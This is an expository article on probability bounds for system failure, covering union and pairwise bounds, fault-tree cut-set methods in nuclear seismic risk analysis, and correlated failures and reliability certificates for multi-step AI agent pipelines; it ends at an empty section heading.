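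This range is the best possible, because the last two columns describe machines that match all the data and whose failure probabilities are the two ends of the range. The tree bound happens to equal the upper end. At the lower end, the motor never fails alone, so the machine fails only in the 16 runs in which the pump or the valve fails.

As Boros points out, the same equations can answer other questions about the machine if we change the quantity to maximise or minimise. Suppose the machine stopped only if two or more parts failed. That would happen in 15 − 2t runs, so its probability is between 0.07 and 0.13. Assuming independence would give 0.028.

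The program can also expose contradictory data. If 6 of the motor's 10 failures coincided with a pump failure and 6 with a valve failure, at least 2 must have coincided with both. The program would then have no solution if the data showed the pump and the valve failing together in only 1 run. Such contradictions can easily arise when the figures come from different test rigs or different years.

Each additional component doubles the number of outcomes, and therefore the number of unknowns. Ten components have 1,024 unknowns, 30 have about a billion, and 100 have about 10^30. For 100 components, the data on pairs supply only 5,051 equations. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that even checking whether a set of joint probabilities is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

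In *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, Yang, Alajaji and Takahara replace the full program with a smaller one that groups outcomes by the number of failures. For 100 components, it has about 485,000 unknowns. It gives the exact range for up to five components. For larger systems, its limits are valid but may be slightly too wide. In their example with ten events, the smaller program gives an upper limit of 0.989, compared with 0.983 from the full program and 1.158 from the tree bound.

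### Lower limits from pairs

A buyer who wants to reject an unreliable machine needs a lower bound on its failure probability. Bonferroni's lower bound, S − S_2, often falls below zero when failures overlap heavily, but several other formulas that use the same data always give a positive one.

Suppose a log has one entry for each component failure, and each entry counts as one divided by the number of failures in its run. The entries for each failed run then add up to 1. For example, a run with three failures has three entries worth a third each. Multiplying the average of these fractions by the average number of failures per run would give the exact probability that at least one component fails, but data on pairs give only the average, over all entries, of the number of failures in the entry's run. Dividing the average number of failures per run by this average gives a result that is too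 low, or at best exact, because runs with many failures contribute more entries and so raise the average over entries.

The Chung–Erdős inequality, published in 1952, uses one average for the whole log:

P(at least one fails) ≥ S / (1 + 2S_2/S).

For the motor, pump and valve, the individual failure probabilities add up to S = 0.30, and the probabilities that each pair fails together add up to S_2 = 0.15. Averaged over all failures, the number of failures in the same run is (0.30 + 2 × 0.15)/0.30 = 2, so the probability that at least one component fails is at least 0.30/2 = 0.15.

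Dawson and Sankoff improved this in 1967 by using the fact that the number of failures in a run is always a whole number. With i equal to 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S_2/S, their limit is

P(at least one fails) ≥ 2S/(i + 1) − 2S_2/(i(i + 1)).

Yang and colleagues prove in their survey that this is the highest lower bound derivable from S and S_2 alone. In the example, it is also 0.15 because the average is already a whole number.

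De Caen's limit, from 1997, uses a separate average for each component. In runs where the motor fails, an average of 2.1 parts fail, counting the motor itself. The averages for the pump and the valve are 2.0 and 1.9, so the limit is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.0 + 0.1/1.9, or about 0.1503. *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events* (Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara, 2000) combines these separate averages with the whole-number correction. The resulting limit is 0.1533 here. It is never below Dawson and Sankoff's or de Caen's, and it exceeds de Caen's by at most 12.5%.

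None of these formulas reaches the true minimum of 0.16, but leaving out the motor does, because at least one of the pump and the valve fails in 16 runs out of 100. Kounias also proposed this approach, which is to calculate S − S_2 for every subset of the components and keep the highest result. A large system has too many subsets to try them all, so Yang and colleagues describe a stepwise search for a good one.

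### What pairs show about the machine with 100 components

The next table shows the tree bound and Dawson and Sankoff's limit for the machine with 100 components, each with a failure probability of 0.001. These probabilities sum to 0.1 in every row.

| How the components fail | Lower limit from pairs | True probability | Upper limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
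| Independently | 0.0950 | 0.0952 | 0.0999 |
| Only when the machine overheats | 0.0092 | 0.0100 | 0.0901 |
| In ten blocks of ten | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| All in the same runs | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the components fail in fixed groups, the tree bound is exact. It links the components of each group with nine pairs and subtracts the probability that both components in each pair fail, which removes all the repeated counts.

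The overheating machine has almost the same failure probability as the one with ten blocks, but its tree bound is nine times too high. The overlap is spread over 4,950 pairs, each with a joint failure probability of only 0.0001, and the tree includes only 99 of them.

In general, no formula can determine how often a machine fails from data on single components and pairs alone. For example, all 100 components of a machine could fail together in 10 runs out of 100,000, and exactly one component could fail in another 9,000 runs, 90 for each component. Every component then fails in 100 runs and every pair fails together in 10, just as in the overheating machine. But this machine fails in 9,010 runs, and the overheating machine in only about 1,000.

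Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a randomly generated system of 17 events. The true probability that at least one event occurs was 0.168. Using the joint probabilities of pairs, their best lower limit was 0.164, but their best upper limit was 0.647, and the tree bound was 0.733. An older method that also uses the joint probabilities of triples lowered the upper limit to 0.221.

Triples require even more data than pairs, so it may be easier to look for the cause of the failures. An engineer who discovers that the machine fails only when it overheats can get an upper limit of 0.01 on the probability of failure by measuring the overheating rate, without measuring 4,950 pairs.

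### How many trials joint failures require

All these limits assume that the joint failure probabilities are correct. In practice, the engineers estimate these probabilities from tests, so an upper limit on the machine's risk has to allow for errors in the estimates. The engineers need a cautiously high value for each probability they add and a cautiously low value for each one they subtract.

The tree bound for the motor, pump and valve uses five estimates. To have 95% confidence in the result, the engineers can divide the 5% allowance for error equally among them, as in a Bonferroni correction, so that each estimate has a 1% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction. The table uses the normal approximation to the sampling error and shows the limits they would get if every test produced exactly the expected share of failures.

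| Trials behind each estimate | Upper limit from single parts | Upper limit with two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With 1,000 trials for each estimate, or 5,000 in all, the data on pairs reduce the upper limit only to 0.29. If the assembled machine failed in 190 of 1,000 runs, the upper limit would be 0.21. Data on pairs are therefore mainly useful when nobody can run the whole machine or when the records already exist.

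These parts fail often, but when failures are rare, an engineer may never see two components fail together and so may have nothing to subtract. Testing a pair without seeing a joint failure also does little to establish a lower limit on the machine's risk, because that limit requires proof that joint failures are rare. If each component fails with probability 0.001, then 299 trials without a joint failure show that the joint probability is below 0.01, but it already cannot exceed 0.001. Showing that it is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 trials for a single pair.

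Small errors also add up when there are many pairs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bonferroni inequalities*, these errors can outweigh the main terms and make the bounds impractical. In the machine with 100 components, an error of 0.00001 in every joint failure probability could change S − S_2 by 0.0495, about half of the original sum. The same error could change the tree bound by only 0.00099, because the tree has 99 pairs.

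The tree bound has a different weakness if the engineers use the same data to choose the pairs and to estimate their joint probabilities. Suppose the 100 components fail independently and the engineers log 100,000 runs. Each pair has about a 10% chance of failing together at least once, so around 470 of the 4,950 pairs will do so by chance. Kruskal's algorithm picks its 99 pairs from these and subtracts at least 0.00099, ten times the correct amount. To avoid this, the engineers can choose pairs based on the machine's design, such as components that share a power supply, or choose them using half of the log and estimate their joint probabilities from the other half.

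## Calculating a system's failure probability from its fault tree

A system's design often shows which failures share a cause, even when nobody has data on joint failures. Engineers record this in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures can cause the system to fail. The method originated in US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early calculation for Apollo gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the fault tree method after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), based on the US regulator's training course, became the leading reference.

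### Gates and minimal cut sets

The top event of a fault tree is the failure that the analyst wants to explain. Gates connect each failure to its causes. A failure above an OR gate occurs if any one of its causes occurs, as in a series system, while a failure above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do, as in a redundant system. The branches end in basic events, which are component failures that the analyst doesn't trace any further.

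Suppose a cooling pump stops if its motor fails or it loses electricity. The electricity comes from the grid or, if the grid fails, from a diesel generator that a switch has to connect.

- The pump stops (OR)
  - The motor fails (A)
  - The pump has no electricity (AND)
    - The grid fails (B)
    - The backup supply fails (OR)
      - The generator fails (C)
      - The switch fails (D)

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that is no longer a cut set. The pump's minimal cut sets are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The set {B, C, D} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because B and C are enough to stop the pump. The pump stops exactly when all the events in at least one minimal cut set happen, so its failure probability is the probability of a union. The union bound therefore applies to cut sets just as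 it does to components.

Cut sets are useful even without probabilities. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* describes a system that closes a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. It needs two of its three pressure sensors, its only logic unit and one of its two valves. The minimal cut sets are the three pairs of sensors, the pair of valves, and the logic unit alone. If every part fails independently with probability 0.01, the cut sets' probabilities add up to 0.0104. The logic unit accounts for 0.01 of that, so adding a third valve would barely reduce the total.

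### Three ways to combine the cut sets

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. Suppose in a given month the motor fails with probability 0.01, the grid with probability 0.1, and the generator and switch with probability 0.2 each. Then {A} has probability 0.01, and {B, C} and {B, D} each have probability 0.02.

The simplest calculation, and the default in many programs, is to add these three numbers, which gives 0.050.

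The second calculation treats the cut sets as if they were independent of one another:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.0492.

Engineers call the result the minimal cut upper bound. In *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018) trace it to a 1962 report by Esary and Proschan at Boeing.

The third calculation is exact and uses a binary decision diagram. Each node in the diagram represents one basic event and has two branches, one for failure and one for working. The paths through the diagram are mutually exclusive, so the analyst can add the probabilities of those that end in system failure. The table shows these paths for the pump. The last column is for a strong earthquake, in which the motor fails with probability 0.3, the grid with 0.8, and the generator and the switch with 0.7 each.

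| Path on which the pump stops | Ordinary month | Strong earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| The motor fails | 0.0100 | 0.300 |
| The motor works, but the grid and the generator fail | 0.0198 | 0.392 |
| The motor and the generator work, but the grid and the switch fail | 0.0158 | 0.118 |
| Total | 0.0456 | 0.810 |

The three methods differ by less than a tenth in the ordinary month, but in the earthquake the sum is useless.

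| Method | Ordinary month | Strong earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the cut sets | 0.050 | 1.42 |
| Minimal cut upper bound | 0.0492 | 0.864 |
| Binary decision diagram (exact) | 0.0456 | 0.810 |

Analysts don't always use the exact method because the diagram can become too large. A program keeps it as small as possible by storing identical parts only once, but *Zero-suppressed ternary decision diagram algorithm for solving noncoherent fault trees* (Jung, 2024) reports that the calculation still often fails for the large trees of nuclear plants, which can have tens of thousands of gates.

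Even the list of cut sets can become too long to handle. An AND gate above three OR gates with 100 different basic events each produces a million cut sets. Programs therefore leave out cut sets whose probability is below some cutoff, such as 10^−12, and the sum is then no longer an upper limit for the whole tree. The union bound shows that 10 million omitted cut sets, each with a probability below 10^−12, can add at most 0.00001 to the failure probability. That is negligible for the pump, but too much for a nuclear plant with a calculated risk of one in a million per year.

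### Why the cut upper bound is between the other two

For a tree that has only OR and AND gates and whose basic events are independent,

exact probability ≤ minimal cut upper bound ≤ sum of the cut sets.

The second inequality holds because the cut upper bound is the independence estimate applied to cut sets instead of components, and an independence estimate never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities.

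The first inequality holds because cut sets can share basic events. The generator's cut set {B, C} and the switch's cut set {B, D} both require the grid to fail. In the ordinary month, {B, D} has probability 0.02. But if {B, C} has occurred, the grid is already down, so {B, D} requires only a switch failure, which has probability 0.2. Both cut sets occur with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, ten times the 0.0004 they would have if they were independent. The cut upper bound is too high because it subtracts too little for this overlap.

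In *Probability subtraction method for accurate quantification of seismic multi-unit probabilistic safety assessment*, Park and Jung (2021) justify the inequality by pointing out that any two cut sets with a shared event occur together more often than independence implies. This pairwise property doesn't prove the inequality for three or more cut sets, as the example of the three pumps and the power cut showed. The full proof uses the fact that cut sets built from independent basic events are associated, because an extra component failure can never undo a cut set.

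The cut upper bound does little to correct for shared events. Suppose a system fails if its power supply and at least one of 20 backup parts fail, and each of these 21 components has a failure probability of 0.09. The probabilities of the 20 cut sets sum to 0.162 and the cut upper bound is 0.150, but the exact probability is 0.076. All the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, as the NASA handbook's rule requires, but the sum is more than twice the true value.

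If all 21 probabilities were 0.001 instead, the sum would be only 1% too high. *Some remarks on rare-event approximation* (Collet, 1996) likewise concludes that the sum is accurate when all the basic events are improbable, and that the cut upper bound is then only negligibly better. How improbable the events have to be depends on how many cut sets share an event.

All three results can be too low if the basic events in a cut set are dependent, as with the load-sharing pumps. Suppose half of the grid failures in the ordinary month come from storms that also flood the generator. The grid and the generator then both fail with probability at least 0.05, so the pump stops with probability at least 0.0595 if motor failures are independent of the storms. The analyst has to add the storm to the tree as a separate basic event or account for it with a method such as the beta factor.

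### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

For a nuclear plant, the top event is usually core damage, meaning serious overheating of the reactor fuel. In most accidents that analysts consider, each component is very unlikely to fail, but a strong earthquake can make failure likely. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Insights gained from applying negate-down during quantification for seismic probabilistic safety assessment*, use published strength data to show that a plant's outside power supply fails with a probability of nearly 0.9 when the ground acceleration reaches 0.6 g (60% of the acceleration due to gravity).

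Analysts divide earthquakes into intervals by ground acceleration. For each interval, they multiply the frequency of such earthquakes by the probability of core damage if one occurs. *A Simple Approach to Calculate CDF with Non-rare Events in Seismic PSA* (Lim, 2021) uses a Korean plant to compare adding the cut sets' probabilities with correcting that sum using a binary decision diagram. For earthquakes between 0.1 g and 0.2 g, the sum was 3.9 times too high for one group of accidents but exactly right for another. Over all six groups, it was about 3.1 times too high.

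Lim also found that analysts can keep summing cut set probabilities if they first rewrite the part of the tree containing high-probability, earthquake-caused failures to make its cut sets mutually exclusive. They can do this by hand because a Korean plant model has only a few dozen such failures. For the group with the largest error, the sum was then within 3% of the corrected result.

Such errors can distort a plant's priorities because they affect some risks much more than others. At the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer replaced the cut upper bound with a method based on binary decision diagrams, which also accounted better for safety systems that work. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a third, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. The contribution from earthquakes fell by 43%, but the contribution from ordinary operating disturbances fell by only 5.5%.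 Earthquakes' share of the estimated risk fell from 63% to 52%.

High probabilities also occur outside earthquakes. When Zvoncek and Nusbaumer repeated the comparison for periods when the reactor was shut down or at low power, the largest reduction was 66%, for fires. Some important safety equipment is out of service for maintenance for much of that time, and some human errors are also fairly likely.

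A total can also be accurate when some of its parts are not. Han (2024), in *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification*, checked a conventional calculation against a simulation with a billion trials. At 1.22 g, the calculated probability of core damage was 1% too high, because nearly all of it came from a few kinds of accident that Han had calculated exactly. The calculated probability of one of the remaining accidents was 4.8 times too high, although that accident was so rare that the simulated value was uncertain by about 60%. For a much more common accident, which the simulation estimated precisely, the calculated probability was 2.7 times too high. An engineer who relied on that figure would overestimate the benefit of preventing the accident by the same factor.

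Exact evaluation still requires an assumption about how far earthquake failures depend on one another. Analysts usually assume that identical redundant components always fail together and that all others fail independently. Nakano, Kariya and Ohtori (2026), in *MCS Based Quantification Approach for Seismic PRA Considering Seismic Correlation*, tested this on a model of a hypothetical plant with about 500 components. At 1.46 g, the probability of core damage was 0.167 if all failures were independent and 0.218 if redundant components always failed together. Above about 1.3 g, assuming partial correlation among all the components gave the lowest risk. Redundancy helps little in such a strong earthquake, so the plant behaves more like a series system, and positive dependence makes a series system less likely to fail.

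### Accidents in which some systems work

Nuclear analysts also use event trees, which follow an accident step by step and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. On one path, the emergency power might fail while the emergency cooling works. Calculating this path's probability requires NOT logic, since a system that works is one that has not failed. To save effort, programs usually delete the cut sets that would contradict a success and then treat the success as certain.

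In Jung's example, an accident requires component b and at least one of a and e to fail while c and d both work. If each component fails with probability 0.001, c and d both work with probability 0.998, so leaving out this condition makes the calculated accident probability only 0.2% too high. If each fails with probability 0.9, c and d both work with probability 0.01, and the result is 100 times too high. A binary decision diagram can't correct this error if the analyst builds it from cut sets that no longer include the successes.

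Park and Jung found a large error of this kind in a model of three neighbouring reactors in an earthquake of 0.7 g. The usual method splits the possibilities into seven cases, such as "only reactor 1 has core damage" or "reactors 1 and 2 do, but reactor 3 does not", and adds their probabilities. The total should be the probability that at least one reactor has core damage, but it came to 2.29. Evaluating the same cut sets exactly lowered the total only to 2.12, while the correct probability was about 0.627.

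Most of the error came from ignoring the reactors that were not damaged. The case "only reactor 1" had a calculated probability of 0.563, which is the probability that reactor 1 has core damage whether or not the others do. The correct probability was 0.0016, because reactors 1 and 2 have the same design and nearly always fail together. An earthquake that damages both counts three times in the total, once for each reactor and once for the pair. If it damages all three reactors, it counts seven times.

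Park and Jung avoid the problem by subtracting probabilities. For example, the probability that reactors 1 and 2 have core damage but reactor 3 does not is the probability that the first two do, minus the probability that all three do. Calculating these two probabilities doesn't require NOT logic. The correction matters much less for an ordinary loss of outside power at the same three reactors, where the conventional method was only 5% too high.

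Keeping the successes in the cut sets creates a different problem, because the cut upper bound can then be too low. In an example from Zvoncek and Nusbaumer, a system fails in any of three ways:

- C fails.
- X fails and A fails.
- X works and B fails.

If each component fails with probability 0.2, the three cut sets have probabilities 0.2, 0.04 and 0.16. The cut upper bound is 0.355, which is below the exact probability of 0.36. The bound is too low because it subtracts an overlap between the last two cut sets, which can't occur together since X can't both fail and work. Kim and Kim constructed an event tree in which the bound is 3% below the exact value.

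The sum, here 0.40, is still an upper limit because the union bound holds for any events. Han therefore recommends adding the cut sets' probabilities if many of the cut sets include successes. The cut upper bound is an independence estimate, so the true probability can be at most 1.58 times as high if the cut sets' own probabilities are correct.

### Mixing exact and approximate methods

Programs for large plants often calculate the most important cut sets exactly and use the cut upper bound for the rest. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, describe how RiskSpectrum, a widely used commercial program, does this. If Q_1 is the exact probability for the first group of cut sets and Q_2 is the cut upper bound for the second, the program combines them as

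Q_1 + (1 − Q_1) × Q_2.

This works well if the second group contributes very little. In a strong earthquake, thousands of cut sets can have high probabilities, and the program may run out of memory before it has included enough of them in the diagram. It then moves more cut sets into the second group, whose probability can become high.

Mutually exclusive events make this worse. For example, a plant's rules might forbid maintenance on two pumps at the same time. If the first group contains cut sets with one pump in maintenance and the second contains cut sets with the other, the formula could subtract an overlap that can't occur. To be safe, the program adds Q_1 and Q_2 instead. With Q_1 = 0.7 and Q_2 = 0.6, the sum is 1.3, while the formula would give 0.88. The mixed method can then be less accurate than using the cut upper bound for everything.

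Bäckström and colleagues solve this by sorting most of the cut sets in the second group according to which of the mutually exclusive events each contains. They replace each batch with a single combined event and insert it into the diagram on the matching branch. The diagram then accounts for the mutual exclusivity, but the probability of each batch is still approximate. A small remainder stays outside the diagram to keep the calculation fast. They show the improvement algebraically but give no results for a plant.

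They don't consider the lost precision a major concern for the total, since the true probability of core damage in such an earthquake may be 0.8 or more. If so, assuming that core damage is certain would overestimate its probability by at most 25%. But that assumption would make every safety measure look equally useless in a strong earthquake, so analysts couldn't compare them.

### Failures missing from the tree

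An exact calculation covers only the failures in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that results of about 10^−9 or lower are "fictitious" and usually mean only that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the system to fail. They compare 10^−9 to the chance that a meteoroid or some other catastrophe destroys the Earth.

Even a small chance that a fault tree omits a serious failure mode can outweigh a very low calculated probability. Suppose a tree gives a failure probability of 10^−9, and the analysts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they missed a failure mode with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That possibility adds 10^−7, a hundred times the calculated figure. A fault tree alone therefore can't show that an aircraft meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

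Analysts deliberately omit some causes of failure to keep fault trees manageable. Stamatelatos and colleagues list rules that analysts have used for this, such as leaving out conditions outside the design limits and the pipes and wiring between components. The rules also exclude unforeseen human actions that make a problem worse, since there is almost no limit to what people might do. These omissions are reasonable when other failures are much more likely, but an analyst who calculates a very low total probability should reconsider them.

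A naming mistake can also make the calculated failure probability too low. If one component appears under two names below an AND gate, the program treats its failure as two independent failures and multiplies their probabilities. A component with a failure probability of 0.01 then appears to contribute only 0.0001.

To check a fault tree, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend looking up past failures and finding out why any are missing from the tree. They also suggest comparing the calculated probabilities of subsystem failures with experience, because subsystems usually fail more often than the whole system and so have more failure records.

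## Pipelines of AI agents whose failures are not independent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. A common way to predict its success is to treat the steps as a series system and multiply their success rates. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 would complete a 10-step task with probability 0.90, a 100-step task with probability 0.37 and a 500-step task with probability 0.007.

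For the 10-step task, adding the failure probabilities gives nearly the same answer as assuming independence. For the 100-step task, the sum is 1, and the probability of success could be anything from 0 to 0.99. Predictions for long tasks therefore depend heavily on whether the failures are independent.

### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the multiplication rule to data from the research organisation METR. METR had agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and measured each task's length by how long it took humans. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord's model is that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. With a 50% horizon of h, its probability of completing a task of length t is then

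0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like a radioactive half-life.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

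The match is worse for other models. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Humans depart even further from a constant rate. They succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. A constant rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the correct value for six hours).

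Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The probability of success becomes

0.5^((t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

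The next table shows how much k matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 31% |

A 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds is absurd, and shows how little these curves can be trusted far from the data. METR's type of curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart would take more than 10,000 easy tasks. These data therefore don't show how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

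### Task difficulty and error correction

The failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent completes a one-hour task with probability 0.9 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.01 for a two-hour task. The agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, the last two figures would be 25% and 6%.

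When tasks vary in difficulty, multiplying average success rates underestimates the chance of completing a long task, just as it does for components that share a failure rate. Ord mentioned this effect in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with shape parameter k below 1 could come from tasks in which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these three possibilities.

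Error correction can lower an agent's failure rate without changing the shape of the curve. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but immediately repairs 90% of its mistakes, its failure probability per step is 0.001. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.90 instead of 0.37, but the failure rate is still constant and the half-life is ten times longer. For the rate to fall during a task, repairs have to become more effective as the work goes on, perhaps because the agent wrote good tests early. Undetected mistakes can make the rate rise, since a wrong assumption in step 3 may make every later step more likely to fail.

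Hamilton suggests that humans have a lower k because they are better at correcting errors. But k was no lower for more capable AI models, even though their overall failure rate was much lower. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated actions that hadn't worked. Both observations make sense if newer models correct a larger share of their mistakes at every stage of a task.

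Zhao separates difficulty from changes within a task with repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in two runs as to complete a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both probabilities are 41%. The single two-hour run is more likely to succeed than both one-hour runs if the rate falls during a task, and less likely if it rises.

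In METR's data, none of Zhao's main analyses found a falling rate for any model at 95% confidence. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, including GPT-5, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. The newer release is less clear. Comparing runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate for three of the five models that had enough data. But none of ten models showed a rising rate when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated.

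The method assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. Even a real rise could occur because longer tasks demand more from an agent per minute, not because its errors compound. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations. Until then, Hamilton's curve is best read as describing success across many tasks, and an operator can't use it to conclude that an agent halfway through a particular task has passed the riskiest part.

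### Two agents on 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured joint failures directly by giving pairs of agents 18,000 short missions in retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and both had to meet their specifications. Ordinary code scored every answer, so no AI judge could introduce errors.

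The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second agent ran the same model in 6,000 missions, the smaller Ministral 8B, from the same company, in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from the agents' individual failure rates.

| Second agent's model | Both fail | Exactly one fails | At least one fails | Independence estimate |
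|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 4.0% | 40.3% | 61.9% |
| Different model, same vendor | 38.2% | 13.7% | 51.9% | 70.1% |
| Different model and vendor | 33.1% | 8.6% | 41.7% | 60.8% |

When both agents ran the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of these. The pipeline needs both agents to succeed, so assuming independence would overestimate its failure probability by half. If it needed only one to succeed, assuming independence would give a failure probability of 14.6% instead of the actual 36.3%.

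Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the groups using the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. If failures are independent, the odds ratio is 1. It was about 784 when both agents used the same model, 131 when they used different models from the same vendor, and 107 when they used models from different vendors. The two lower ratios are statistically significantly different from 784 but not from each other, so changing the vendor had no clear effect once the model was different.

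The percentage of failed missions on which both agents failed can mislead as a measure of how strongly their failures are linked. It was 73.6% with the same vendor and 79.5% with a different one, which would suggest that changing vendors makes failures coincide more. But Ministral is weaker than the other two models and failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers the percentage however strongly the failures are linked. The researchers had planned to use a measure with a similar weakness, and they disclose that they switched to the odds ratio after seeing the data.

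A bad answer handed from the first agent to the second can make the second fail, but this can't explain the whole pattern, because the researchers also found it in two smaller experiments in which the agents worked separately. In one of these, two agents always ran Mistral Small while the third agent's model changed. The link between the two unchanged agents stayed the same in all 15 comparisons, so an unrelated difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the main result.

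Bad input probably still mattered a great deal. Mistral Small, as the second agent, failed on 37% of missions when its input came from another copy of itself. With xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Mistral Small failed on 5.9% of 1,901 missions and Grok on only 1.7%. An engineer can't take the second agent's failure probability from a test with clean input, or from a pipeline with a different first agent. Mistral Small failed on every mission that Grok failed, so the pipeline's failure probability was 5.9%, the lowest value that the individual probabilities allow, compared with 7.6% under independence.

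### Guarantees that don't assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculated a certificate, which is a lower bound on the system's reliability that holds with 95% confidence. They bounded how often all four agents succeed, using 717 missions on which the agents ran the same model. They used the linear program from the section on joint failures, with a margin for sampling error around each measured probability.

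| Data used | Range if the measured probabilities were exact | Guaranteed reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 0.508–0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Single agents, pairs and triples | 0.527–0.534 | 0.4116 |

All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. The exact ranges are narrow, so most of the gap between that figure and the guarantees comes from sampling error. Data on triples helped because they limit more directly how often all four agents can succeed. Counting the missions on which all four succeeded would have worked even better, because 382 successes in 717 missions guarantee a reliability of about 0.50.

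Another option is to fit a model of the dependence and calculate the reliability from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, with this method, more data can narrow the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. Suppose three agents each succeed with probability 0.6, and any two both succeed with probability 0.465. A standard model, in which one hidden normally distributed factor affects all three agents, can match these figures exactly, and it gives a probability of 0.392 that all three succeed. But other patterns of failure match the same figures, and in one of them that probability is 0.330.

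More data shrinks the margin for sampling error but not the gap of 0.062, so eventually the whole confidence interval lies above the true value. In simulations of this case, a lower limit that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000. When the hidden-factor model was correct, the limit was valid in 94% to 96% of trials. The researchers chose the least favourable failure pattern possible, so a real error could be much smaller, but data on single agents and pairs aren't enough to determine its size.

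They also offer a certificate for teams that keep checking results and want to stop once they look good enough. To show that a pipeline succeeds more than 80% of the time, the team starts with an imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the pipeline succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the dollar doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the team can certify the pipeline if the dollar reaches $20. Starting with 26 successes in a row would be enough.

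This method works even if the agents' failures aren't independent, as long as an inadequate pipeline's chance of success on the next mission is never above 80%, whatever happened before. The imaginary dollar reached $20 in 4.7% of 8,000 simulated sequences, each with 500 missions and a true success rate of exactly 80%.

### Auditing an intrusion-detection pipeline

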